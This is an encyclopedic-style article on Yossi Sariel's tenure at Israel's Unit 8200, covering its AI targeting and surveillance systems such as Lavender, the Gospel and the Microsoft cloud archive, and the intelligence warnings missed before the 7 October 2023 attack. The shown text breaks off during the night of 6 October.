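# Yossi Sariel, Unit 8200 and the Intelligence Failure of 7 October 2023

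## Unit 8200 and Sariel's case for joining analysts to machines, up to 2021

Yossi Sariel is an Israeli brigadier general who commanded Unit 8200, the army's main signals intelligence unit, from February 2021. On 12 September 2024 he announced his resignation and accepted responsibility for the unit's part in the failure to prevent the attack of 7 October 2023 by Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that ruled Gaza. Before taking command he wrote a book urging intelligence agencies to pair their analysts with machine-learning systems, and some former officers now blame that approach for Israel being caught by surprise.

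### Collecting and assessing

Unit 8200 is often called the Israeli counterpart of the US National Security Agency. Both gather signals intelligence, which is information obtained by intercepting calls, messages, radio and other electronic signals. Elizabeth Dwoskin's investigation for The Washington Post, published in December 2024 and reprinted by the New Zealand Herald, describes Unit 8200 as the army's largest and most prestigious unit. The unit had a reputation for harvesting private messages, emails and call logs with tools that its own engineers built.

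Unit 8200 belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate, or Aman, the army branch that collects and assesses intelligence. The unit mostly collects intelligence, and a separate Research Division mostly assesses it. The division's officers combine the intercepts with information from other sources and tell commanders what an enemy can do and what it probably intends.

In practice, collection and assessment overlap. One person familiar with the unit's systems told The Washington Post that Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb. Recording such a call is collection, but recognising the code is already interpretation, and the unit's own linguists and analysts do much of that work. Judging whether the bomb is part of a plan that Hamas means to carry out soon is assessment. After a surprise attack, it therefore matters whether nobody overheard the preparations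 or senior officers drew the wrong conclusion from what was overheard. Unit 8200 is mainly responsible for the first kind of mistake, though its analysts can also see a danger and be ignored.

Sariel had worked in both collection and research. He grew up in Haifa, enlisted in 1997 and served in Unit 8200 as an intelligence and cyber officer. He was later intelligence officer of the 91st Division and head of the Research Division's northern desk. In *The Human-Machine Team*, writing as Y.S (2021), he complained that collection units had kept most of their raw material from the research units. The official reason was secrecy, which he thought a poor one. He believed the information should belong to everyone in the system.

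### The attacks of 2015

Sariel's larger idea came from his next post, as intelligence officer of Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank. In autumn 2015, Israel faced a wave of stabbings and car-rammings by Palestinians acting alone. Many of the attackers were teenagers previously unknown to the security services, according to *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine.

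That made the usual methods nearly useless. An agency that watches an armed group can tap its leaders' phones, recruit an informer or follow the money, but a teenager who picks up a kitchen knife has no commander whose phone can be tapped. Y.S. recalled going "from funeral to funeral" that October and finding after each attack some sign that might have allowed the army to stop it, if anyone had been looking. He added that the attackers themselves sometimes did not know the day before what they would do.

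The data-gathering project he then led started with the whole population instead of individual suspects. If anyone might attack, the army would need data on everyone, and software to pick out the few people worth an analyst's time. Anonymous intelligence officers told +972 that Sariel became obsessed with "tracking everyone, all the time", a remark that Reason's *Israel Used Microsoft To Build a Massive Domestic Eavesdropping System* (2025) also quotes. The word "obsessed" is theirs, but the ambition is in Sariel's book, where he holds up Google as a company that sets out to know "everything about everyone".

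Y.S describes the procedure as a series of passes between people and software:

1. Analysts set the limits of the search and supply characteristics of past attackers.
2. Analysts and software together work these into a profile of a likely attacker.
3. The software runs the profile against the mass of data and returns names.
4. Analysts check the names and decide what to do about them.

He reports that this process helped prevent "tens" of lone attacks every month. The claim is hard to test because, if attackers may not know a day ahead that they will attack, nobody can say with confidence which of the people stopped would have done so. He also does not report how many harmless people the software flagged, a number that tends to be large when the events are rare. If 100 people in a population of one million were going to carry out an attack, a program that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged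 only 1% of everyone else would return about 10,000 names, more than 99% of them belonging to people who would not have attacked. These figures are invented, but any search for rare attackers in a large population has the same problem. The process therefore depends heavily on the fourth step.

### A year in Washington

In 2019 Sariel took a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington, a Pentagon-funded institution that trains security officials from many countries. A professor there told The Washington Post anonymously that the two shared a radical vision of AI on the battlefield and thought Israel should move ahead of its more cautious American allies. The professor remembered Sariel's attitude as "this thing is moving fast, faster than anybody realises".

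The book grew out of that year. Sariel had gone to Washington partly to improve his English, and by his own account he talked about AI to everyone he met, until his nine-year-old daughter told him that it was not so interesting. Nadav Zafrir, who had commanded Unit 8200 from 2009 to 2013, helped him turn the manuscript into a book. It appeared in May 2021 under the name Brigadier General Y.S., because the army keeps the identity of the unit's commander secret. (The Guardian worked out who he was in 2024.)

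### What machines do better, and what they cannot do

The title refers to Sariel's central idea, the human-machine team, in which analysts and learning software work together, each doing what it does better. Software can draw conclusions from far more data than people could read. But he writes that a machine does not understand context, has no feelings or ethics, and cannot think "out of the box". He gives the example of the board game Go, in which a program beat a human champion in 2015. People had to invent the game before any program could learn it. He allows that software might one day offer a government options in a choice between war and peace, but insists that people would still have to choose.

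His model for the partnership is *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying religious texts in pairs. In the Talmudic story he retells, Rabbi Yohanan loses a study partner who met each of his ideas with 24 objections. The replacement offers 24 reasons why the rabbi is right, and the rabbi despairs because agreement produces no new knowledge. The story is awkward for Sariel's argument. In the procedure for finding lone attackers, the software returns people who fit the analysts' idea of what an attacker looks like, so any objection to that idea has to come from a person.

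### Prediction, and the trouble with rare events

Sariel takes his definition of prediction from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who define it as using information you have to generate information you don't have. So a guess about where a rocket launcher is now counts as a prediction, even though it isn't about the future.

Good guesses of this sort need many kinds of data in one place. Y.S. gives the example of a query for a person who has spoken to someone in Iran, lives within 100 metres of a suspicious site, was seen driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night. Answering it takes phone intercepts, camera footage and location records, and the query fails if any of these is in a separate database.

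Analysts used to read through hundreds of reports looking for pieces of a puzzle. Now that data is almost unlimited, Sariel argues, the answer to nearly every question has already been collected, and analysts who find nothing "must assume that we have not asked the right question". This assumption, the boldest in the book, suits a search for teenagers who post their anger online much better than it suits an enemy who knows about the eavesdropping and keeps important conversations off the phone. With such an enemy, an empty result may mean that the information was never collected.

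Sariel did see part of the difficulty. He notes that machine learning needs thousands of examples, while each war is a singular event, and that enemies will try to mislead the software. He proposes building models on the data that surround a conflict rather than on the features of past conflicts, but the book gives no example of such a model forecasting a war. His analysts could learn from a series of similar cases in the lone attacks of 2015, but there are hardly any such cases for a large surprise attack.

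### Targets and the human bottleneck

The book's most detailed military proposal is for what Sariel calls a "targets machine". Unit 8200 had long helped to maintain a target bank, a list of vetted places and people that the army could strike in a war. The Washington Post summarises Sariel's plan as advanced "target banks" holding the names, locations and behaviour patterns of thousands of suspects. In his main example, the enemy is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, with tens of thousands of rocket launchers hidden in towns and villages.

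Y.S. explains that engineers build the machine by gathering data on the area and its people and choosing features that might reveal a target. A few strong features come from secret sources. Hundreds of others are weak, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member or changing phones every few months. Engineers check the model against targets the army has already confirmed, then train it, test it on fresh data, adjust the weights and use it to identify possible new targets. He writes that a match of 70% or 80% in testing is usually "good enough". He does not say what happens to the rest, which is a serious omission because the output is a list of bombing targets.

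Sariel imagines 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones on each day of fighting. People must find and then approve each target, which is too slow to reach those numbers. He calls this delay the "human bottleneck" and wants the human-machine team to "blast the bottleneck wide open". He also says that people and machines would make the resulting decisions jointly, that the team would help monitor ethical questions, and that better information on who is at a site would spare civilians.

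How far these aims conflict depends on how long a person spends on each target. Reviewing 1,500 targets a day would take 250 hours of officers' time at ten minutes each, which a modest staff could manage, but 3,000 hours at two hours each. Sariel doesn't say how long a review should take, though this largely determines whether officers judge the targets or just approve them. The question became practical when the army used two targeting programs, the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza.

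Sariel also proposed a "smart border" for defence. It would combine cameras, drones, phone identifiers and other sensors along a chosen stretch of frontier, with software to detect anything unusual and a group of analysts to use and improve the software. The threats he lists include the tunnels that Hamas dug from Gaza.

All of this needs storage and computing power that armies lack. Y.S argues that secret data must move to the cloud, meaning large shared data centres, and that only companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run clouds big enough. He calls the CIA's decision to use Amazon's cloud only a first step. He estimates that security agencies buy in about 20% of the products and capabilities they need, and he wants them to buy in 80% for digital work. As commander, he later took the idea to Microsoft.

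### The forecast about linguists

The best-known claim in the book is about the people who listen to intercepted calls. Y.S. writes that agencies will still need these analysts in five years, but that "more than 80% of their tasks can be replaced by machines". The Washington Post gives a slightly different version, in which Sariel concluded that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts in five years.

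The difference counts in his favour, because an analyst who no longer has to transcribe routine calls could spend the time on difficult ones. Elsewhere in the book he says that analysts have become more important. But he also writes that by 2040 the posts of linguists and aerial-image analysts "will almost disappear". Within a few years, he would hand more than half of cross-checking, the work of testing one report against another, to machines.

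This is hard to reconcile with his view that machines do not understand context. In an eavesdropping unit, the person who does understand it is very often the linguist, who knows that "watermelon" may mean a bomb and that a familiar voice sounds nervous today. Sariel describes the linguist's job mainly as listening and translating, which makes it look easy to automate. His two positions are consistent only if software can pass the few calls that need a human listener to the few people left. To do that, it would have to recognise an odd call without understanding the context that makes it odd, and the book does not explain how it could.

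### Taking command

In the summer of 2020 Aviv Kohavi, then the army's chief of staff, picked Sariel to lead Unit 8200. Kohavi believed strongly in AI tools, and the book cites a 2014 article he co-wrote calling for deep technological and cultural change to get intelligence to troops in the field. Sariel took command on 28 February 2021. Five former military leaders told The Washington Post that the unit had already been experimenting with data science for more than seven years.

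He also arrived with views on how to run such a place. Y.S advises leaders who want innovation to trust their people and use as little hierarchy as they can. He also warns against changing too much at once, recalling that the 2006 war against Hezbollah caught the Israeli army in the middle of a transformation. He concludes that a commander has to maintain old skills while building new ones, because the next war could start at any minute.

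## The targeting and data systems built under Sariel, and their use in Gaza

Much of the technology now associated with Sariel existed before he took command. Its foundation was a single database for all Israeli military intelligence, called the pool. Unit 8200 built it with the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, after the 2006 war against Hezbollah. At the time, intelligence units typically did not share what they knew with soldiers in the field. According to The Washington Post, the unit's leaders later considered hiring specialists such as the American company Palantir to make sense of the data, but decided to write their own software.

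The unit also already had its target bank. Lavender, a program that scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, dates from 2020, according to three people familiar with the systems. Around the same time, the army set up a targeting directorate with hundreds of officers and soldiers. Kohavi said the directorate was three years old in a 2023 interview quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”*.

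Sariel sped this work up and championed the Gospel (Habsora), software that combines the output of many algorithms to recommend targets. He also backed a reorganisation of the unit that divided intelligence work among what commanders called "AI factories", at a new targets centre on the Nevatim airbase in southern Israel. Each division wrote hundreds of algorithms for particular jobs and shared their predictions across the chain of command. Soldiers in the field also got apps, including Hunter, which gave them direct access to intelligence, and Z-Tube, which showed live video of places they were about to enter.

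The unit's staff also changed. One person told The Washington Post that 60% of the unit worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, double the share a decade earlier. Sariel had commanded for less than three of those ten years, so he probably inherited part of the shift. Three people said he and other intelligence leaders cut Arabic specialists, removed several officers who seemed resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Some former officers argue that these changes made the unit worse at warning of an attack.

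### From raw signals to the target bank

If Hamas buried a rocket launcher under a field, traces of it might appear in drone footage, intercepted calls or readings from underground seismic monitors. The unit collected billions of such signals and paired them with databases of phone numbers, social media profiles, chat groups and known contacts.

Separate algorithms then looked for particular clues. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal its digging. A former officer said these tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The Gospel combined the estimates of hundreds of algorithms and gave analysts the coordinates of likely targets.

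A human analyst vetted each recommendation and could view the information behind it. The target bank's rules required at least two independent sources, and analysts had to keep every entry up to date. Five people told The Washington Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve each target before it entered the bank. A finished entry could specify a single floor of an apartment building.

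The software therefore saved time mainly in the search, and the hours needed for checking still grew with the number of targets.

Accounts differ on how Lavender relates to the Gospel. The Washington Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that draws on the various algorithms. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war, describes two separate systems, with the Gospel marking buildings and Lavender marking people. Most of the later allegations about hasty approval concern Lavender.

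### The 11-day war of May 2021

The army first used these systems in war in May 2021, during 11 days of fighting with Hamas. (The Washington Post misdates the fighting to June.) A commander from Unit 8200 later said in a lecture at Tel Aviv University that data science had helped the army hit 450 targets. Apparently in the same lecture, the head of the unit's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", said that the system had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads by their similarity to known militants.

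The best-known figures come from Kohavi, who said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year. Once the army switched on "this machine", he said, it produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because it is between an ordinary year and a war in which a directorate of hundreds was working on little else. Kohavi also counted targets without giving the share that turned out to be correct. Sariel cannot take most of the credit or blame for the targets, because he took command about ten weeks before the war began, which was too little time to build and test a system of this size. He may have influenced the work from earlier posts.

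Senior officers were delighted nonetheless. Blaise Misztal, an American policy analyst whom the army briefed in 2021, recalled that the officers wanted to talk only about "the world's first AI war".

### How Lavender scores people

Lavender worked much like the targets machine in Sariel's book. Engineers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched for people who resembled them. It gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100, using some of the clues described in the book, such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone.

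Someone has to set the score above which a person is listed as a target. "B.", a senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that on days when the army ran out of targets it "attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like the known militants, so a larger share of them should be mistakes. B. said that at times the program began to return police officers and civil defence workers.

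The training data made this worse, according to someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender. It included data on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom this source did not consider militants. Training on them would lead the program to treat some civilian habits of communication as suspicious. Another common error arose when a militant gave his phone to his son or brother, whom the army might then bomb.

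### Where the 37,000 and the 10% come from

The standard summary of Lavender uses two figures from the +972 investigation, which reported that the system flagged 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants.

The first figure is a peak. B. said the number "changed all the time" because it depended on where officers set the threshold. It includes everyone the program marked as a potential target, and the army did not necessarily attack all of them. The army denied that any such kill list existed.

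The 10% figure comes from a check that intelligence staff made about two weeks into the war. They manually examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that the program had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale.

A sample of that size leaves some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes among 37,000 people. A larger problem is that the sample may have come from a list with a higher threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names. If so, the error rate among the 37,000 was probably above 10%.

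The 10% figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. +972 says in one passage that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10% were not members of its military wing. These tests differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. On the looser test, a civil defence worker might count as a correct identification. The figure of 3,700 is therefore a reasonable illustration of what the army was willing to accept, rather than a count of actual people.

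### Checks in wartime

Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that after 7 October 2023 the army bombed much of its existing target bank and used the Gospel to refill it. On 2 November the army announced that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets in Gaza, an average of about 440 a day.

About 300 soldiers staffed the targets centre around the clock. They took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said that it lowered the requirement to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male.

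B. told +972 that he did the same check, listening for a male voice and spending about 20 seconds on each person. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, 300 soldiers could check 37,000 names in about 40 minutes, whereas at five hours a name they would need more than seven weeks of 12-hour days.

The army disputes this account. It told +972 that an analyst must independently examine every target, and that its software only assists officers. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. In an official account last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) also present the Gospel and Lavender as support for analysts.

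Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, a person approves the target, but they disagree about how much that person does first. The army mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they saw people do. Two news organisations heard about the male-only check from anonymous sources, which makes it more credible, although some of those sources could be the same people. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds.

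### Who was in the building

Even when a target's name had been checked, a strike could kill other people. +972's sources said the army often attacked suspected militants at home because they were easier to find there. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered the family house. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Several times, the target had left the house before the bomb fell.

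The army also had to estimate how many civilians were present. The intelligence officer who spoke to The Washington Post said his unit received orders to do this for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mobile tower to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the system showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb.

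The officer was stunned by how crude this was. A phone might be off or out of power, and small children do not carry one. Even a perfect count for a district would not show how many people were in a particular building. If 2,000 people remained in a district of 10,000, the rate would be 20% and every building would get a green light, including one where several families had taken shelter together. The officer said the army could have phoned people to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

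Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The army had not replied to the detailed questions the organisation sent in May 2024, according to *Gaza*, its release on the same research.

### Did the software increase civilian deaths?

By December 2024, Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 dead, more than half of them women and children. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and the army calls the ministry's data unreliable. The total also doesn't show how many people died in strikes that began with a software recommendation.

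+972's sources attributed thousands of deaths to Lavender, but their accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. According to the investigation, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one source, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, officers followed Lavender almost automatically for only a very short period. Other sources describe a longer period, in which the lists grew to include tens of thousands of people a few weeks later.

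People also made the decisions that most endangered civilians. In earlier wars the army had reserved attacks on private homes for senior commanders. After 7 October it decided that members of Hamas's military wing of any rank were legitimate targets. Two sources told +972 that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, said the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. The army says it weighs the expected harm of each attack individually and follows international law.

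But software made this policy practical. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members of Hamas before the war, so it did not know who they were. Without a program to identify them, the army could have declared them all targets but would have struggled to find most of them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies the military use of AI, argues that faster targeting and a higher tolerance for civilian deaths together produced a higher toll.

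By contrast, the army says that its tools have "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. This could be true of a single strike, since an analyst with more information may choose better, but total civilian deaths could still rise. An army that halves the civilian deaths per strike but carries out four times as many strikes will kill twice as many civilians. Sylvia (2025), writing in the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, notes that the army has not given access to the systems, and concludes from the available information that it used AI to expand and speed up targeting, not to refine it.

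Some officers defended the approach on other grounds. One of them, B., trusted a statistical program more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Everyone there had lost people on 7 October, he said, and the machine "did it coldly". His concern about revenge is serious, but Lavender could remove emotion from only one decision, because grieving people still set the threshold and the number of civilian deaths they would accept.

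### The phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

The project most clearly Sariel's is a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls. In late 2021 he met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's headquarters. According to +972 Magazine, he won Nadella's support for a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The magazine investigated the project with the Israeli outlet Local Call and The Guardian, using leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

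Until then the unit had stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. Azure gave it room to store the calls of millions. The system began operating in 2022, according to the Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Several Israeli sources described the aim as storing "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services, and Unit 8200's share of the data is unknown. If calls averaged three minutes, a million an hour would fill even the full 11,500 terabytes in less than six months.

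Some people inside the unit objected to using Microsoft's cloud. One source said that buying servers would have been much cheaper, and others disliked keeping secret material abroad. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that foreign courts might restrict the service over human rights violations. Sariel went ahead anyway, and one intelligence source said that "for Yossi, 'cloud' and 'Microsoft' are buzzwords."

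Intelligence sources said that the archive of phone calls helped prevent attacks and saved Israeli lives. Three of them said that the army also used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the archive.

Microsoft (2025) initially denied any wrongdoing, announcing in May that two reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the investigation appeared in August, the company said that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity, that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The army went further, saying that Microsoft "is not and has not been" helping it store or process data.

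Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific services, Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). The investigators looked at Microsoft's business records and never opened the stored files, so they could confirm the military's use of the storage but not its contents. Microsoft nevertheless told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service by storing surveillance data, Davies and Abraham reported in *Israel/OPT* (2025).

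Microsoft says in its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that it still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI services despite the restriction. It also promises closer scrutiny of national security contracts. The ministry apparently planned to move the disputed data to a competitor. By May 2026, defence units had shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left that month after an internal inquiry into its work for the ministry.

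Some of the recordings may have remained on Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on court filings in the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls from that day. A Shin Bet representative said Israeli authorities had been unable to retrieve the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access to the cloud services where they were stored. Unless the Shin Bet kept these recordings separately from the army's data, the filing contradicts the army's claim that Microsoft had no part in storing that data. The filing concerns only one suspect, however, and does not prove mass surveillance.

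## The missed warnings, the resignation and what followed

The al-Muhtadi recordings date from the day of the attack, but Unit 8200 had obtained Hamas's invasion plan more than a year earlier. One of the unit's analysts had also warned that Hamas was rehearsing it. On 7 October 2023 about 5,000 attackers followed that plan, crossing from Gaza, killing around 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

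### Jericho Wall

Israel picked up an early version of the plan in 2018. The Shin Bet did not consider it a realistic threat, according to the agency's own inquiry, reported by WFIU (2025). In spring 2022 Unit 8200 found a much more detailed version, about 40 pages long, which the army code-named Jericho Wall. Israel's Channel 12 reported that the unit had it by April, while Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* gives the date as May.

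Under the plan, Hamas would attack on a Sabbath or a Jewish holiday, knock out cameras and communications equipment with drones, and then storm army bases and kibbutzim (communal villages) near the border. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute, Hanauer and Connell (2024) conclude that the attack unfolded almost exactly this way.

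They also show that the plan reached officers well outside Unit 8200. In May 2022 the heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, were briefed on it. In July the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, told senior commanders that a mass invasion was the gravest threat they faced there. On 27 July Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that nobody acted on the order.

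The leadership then changed, and nobody told the new leaders about Jericho Wall. Ynetnews reported in *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* that Shlomi Binder, who headed the Operations Division on 7 October, was never briefed on it. Herzi Halevi, who was chief of staff by January 2023, first heard of it after the war had begun, although he had previously led both military intelligence and Southern Command. Some officers who read the 2022 version did not know that Israel had found its core four years earlier. Sources told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been working on the plan.

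Most senior officers took the plan for a guide to building up Hamas's forces and thought the group could not yet use it. The Gaza Division wrote in 2022 that it was "not yet possible to determine whether the plan has been fully accepted", according to The New York Times' *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an infiltration by about 70 people.

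Channel 12's sources put more of the blame on Unit 8200. They said that Sariel and an officer known as "Gimel", responsible for signals intelligence, did nothing about the plan, and that the unit never passed it to the chief of staff. The briefings of May and July 2022 are strong evidence that the unit did share Jericho Wall with others. But Sariel could have pressed the matter with the chief of staff, and no account of the period describes him doing so.

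### V's emails

The most persistent warnings came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 known as V, a career soldier who specialised in Hamas. (Some English reports call her W, from the same Hebrew letter.) On 6 July 2023 she sent an email headed "Death in the Kibbutz at all Costs". In late May, two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, had held a long exercise in front of senior Hamas figures. The Jerusalem Post reported that they used jeeps and motorcycles and practised shooting down aircraft. They also captured a mock kibbutz, raised flags over its synagogue and office, and rehearsed an attack on a base with orders to kill the staff.

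V had compared intelligence gathered over a long period with what Hamas was doing on the ground. The comparison answered the main objection to Jericho Wall, which was that the document might only express a wish. Two companies had drilled its steps in front of their leaders, which suggested that Hamas expected to use it.

Her warning stopped at the Gaza Division. Its intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, told her she was describing a "completely imaginary scenario". She contacted the division again in late September after noticing more unusual activity. Amidror still thought a raid unlikely and decided to discuss it after the Sukkot holiday, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, which named him in October 2026. Hamas attacked on Simchat Torah, the festival at the end of Sukkot.

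V tried once more shortly before the attack, in an email to Amidror and several other officers. She borrowed a warning from the biblical book of Ezekiel, "the sword is coming", and wrote that Hamas already had forces trained to carry out the plan.

Amidror was outside Unit 8200, so the unit's analyst had both understood the danger and got her view to the people defending the border. But she had little support. Witnesses told a later review of the army's handling of Jericho Wall that only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence had insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

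The army was slow to acknowledge V. In February 2025 its investigators wrote that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This can only be right if they meant the date, because V had described most of the rest. On 4 October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave her a certificate of appreciation at a ceremony on the lessons of the attack. He called her a clear example of intellectual courage and told commanders not to let critical thinking be suppressed, according to the Hebrew report *התריעה לפני 7 באוקטובר* (קמפינסקי, 2026).

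### The September report and the number of hostages

On 19 September 2023 Unit 8200 completed a document called "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training". It described drills in which Hamas broke into a mock Israeli outpost and took over the synagogue, the communications headquarters and the soldiers' quarters. Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, and its fighters had studied how to hold them in Gaza and when to kill them.

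The estimate was almost exactly right, but accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the document went. Harding (2024) reports both in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*. Junior staff in Unit 8200 said that they had flagged it to senior officers, who ignored them. Army sources told the public broadcaster Kan that the unit had drawn no clear conclusions from the material and had not sent it to the highest-ranking officials. On 1 October, a junior intelligence officer in the Gaza Division found the document and saw its importance, but discussed it only with people even more junior.

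Both versions could be true, since a unit can send out a document without saying it is urgent. But if the army sources are right, part of this failure happened under Sariel's command. V had explained what the Hamas exercises meant, and the September document apparently did not.

### The alert model

Unit 8200 also had a tool meant to warn of a raid in the last hours before it began. After the 2014 Gaza war, a team from the unit, the Shin Bet and the Gaza Division built an alert model to raise an alarm when several signs of an invasion appeared together. It combined intercepted signals about who was preparing to attack, where and when. A former senior intelligence official told Channel 12 that the unit put far more effort into listening once the first signs appeared. In 2014, an earlier version had helped the army find and bomb a tunnel that Hamas meant to use to enter Israel and take hostages.

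Such a model is useful because it combines three signs. Hamas members often moved around or switched phones for harmless reasons, and people would soon ignore an alarm that sounded each time. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sign appeared by chance on one night in ten. If the signs were independent, all three would coincide by chance on only one night in a thousand. But the model would also fail to raise an alarm during a real attack if the unit had stopped collecting one of the three signs.

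In July 2024 Channel 12 reported that the model had deteriorated under Sariel. Former officials said the previous commander had kept it in good order and it had rarely malfunctioned. "But under Yossi's management, it was neglected," one said, adding that it did not work most of the time. Sariel had reportedly tried to shut it down because it was hard to run and maintain, until a female officer objected that this would be unfair to the residents of the south.

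In reply, the army acknowledged that the unit was part of the intelligence failure and called Sariel a "highly decorated officer" whose unit was achieving important results in the war. The reply, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Military Intelligence alert system poorly maintained in lead up to October 7*, did not confirm or deny that the model had broken down.

The accusation is specific, and the officer's objection would be an odd detail to invent. But it comes from anonymous former officials speaking to one broadcaster, and people who helped build a system may be inclined to blame the next commander for its decline. The officials also do not claim to know whether a working model would have produced a warning on 7 October, which would have depended on what the unit was still listening to.

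### The night of 6 October

On Friday 6 October, Unit 8200 detected Hamas activating a component of what Channel 12 called a "highly significant type of weaponry" in northern Gaza. Hamas was also emptying warehouses, and its members were moving as if for an operation. Under army procedures, such a warning should have put the whole border sector on high alert, as a similar one had done about six weeks earlier.

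This time staff at the unit's Yarkon base decided not to telephone and sent only an email, Israel National News reported. It was the eve of Simchat Torah, and apparently nobody opened the email. The division, Southern Command and the chief of staff did not take it into account when they assessed the situation that night. Senior officers told Channel 12 that Hamas would not have attacked that day if the sector had been on high alert, though nobody can know that. Asked about the report, the army pointed to its completed investigations and said the unit was applying their lessons, according to JNS's *IDF unit sent dramatic warning before Oct. 7*.

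If Channel 12 is right, Unit 8200's clearest failure was its handling of the 6 October alert, which required only a phone call under a fixed procedure. The officers who received V's emails, by contrast, had to judge what Hamas could do, and they judged badly.

Around midnight, Israeli intelligence noticed Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards in their phones, which would let them communicate after crossing the border. JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct 7 of Hamas plan* puts the number in the hundreds, but the army's later investigation found dozens. The activations worried some officers, and telephone consultations went on through the night.

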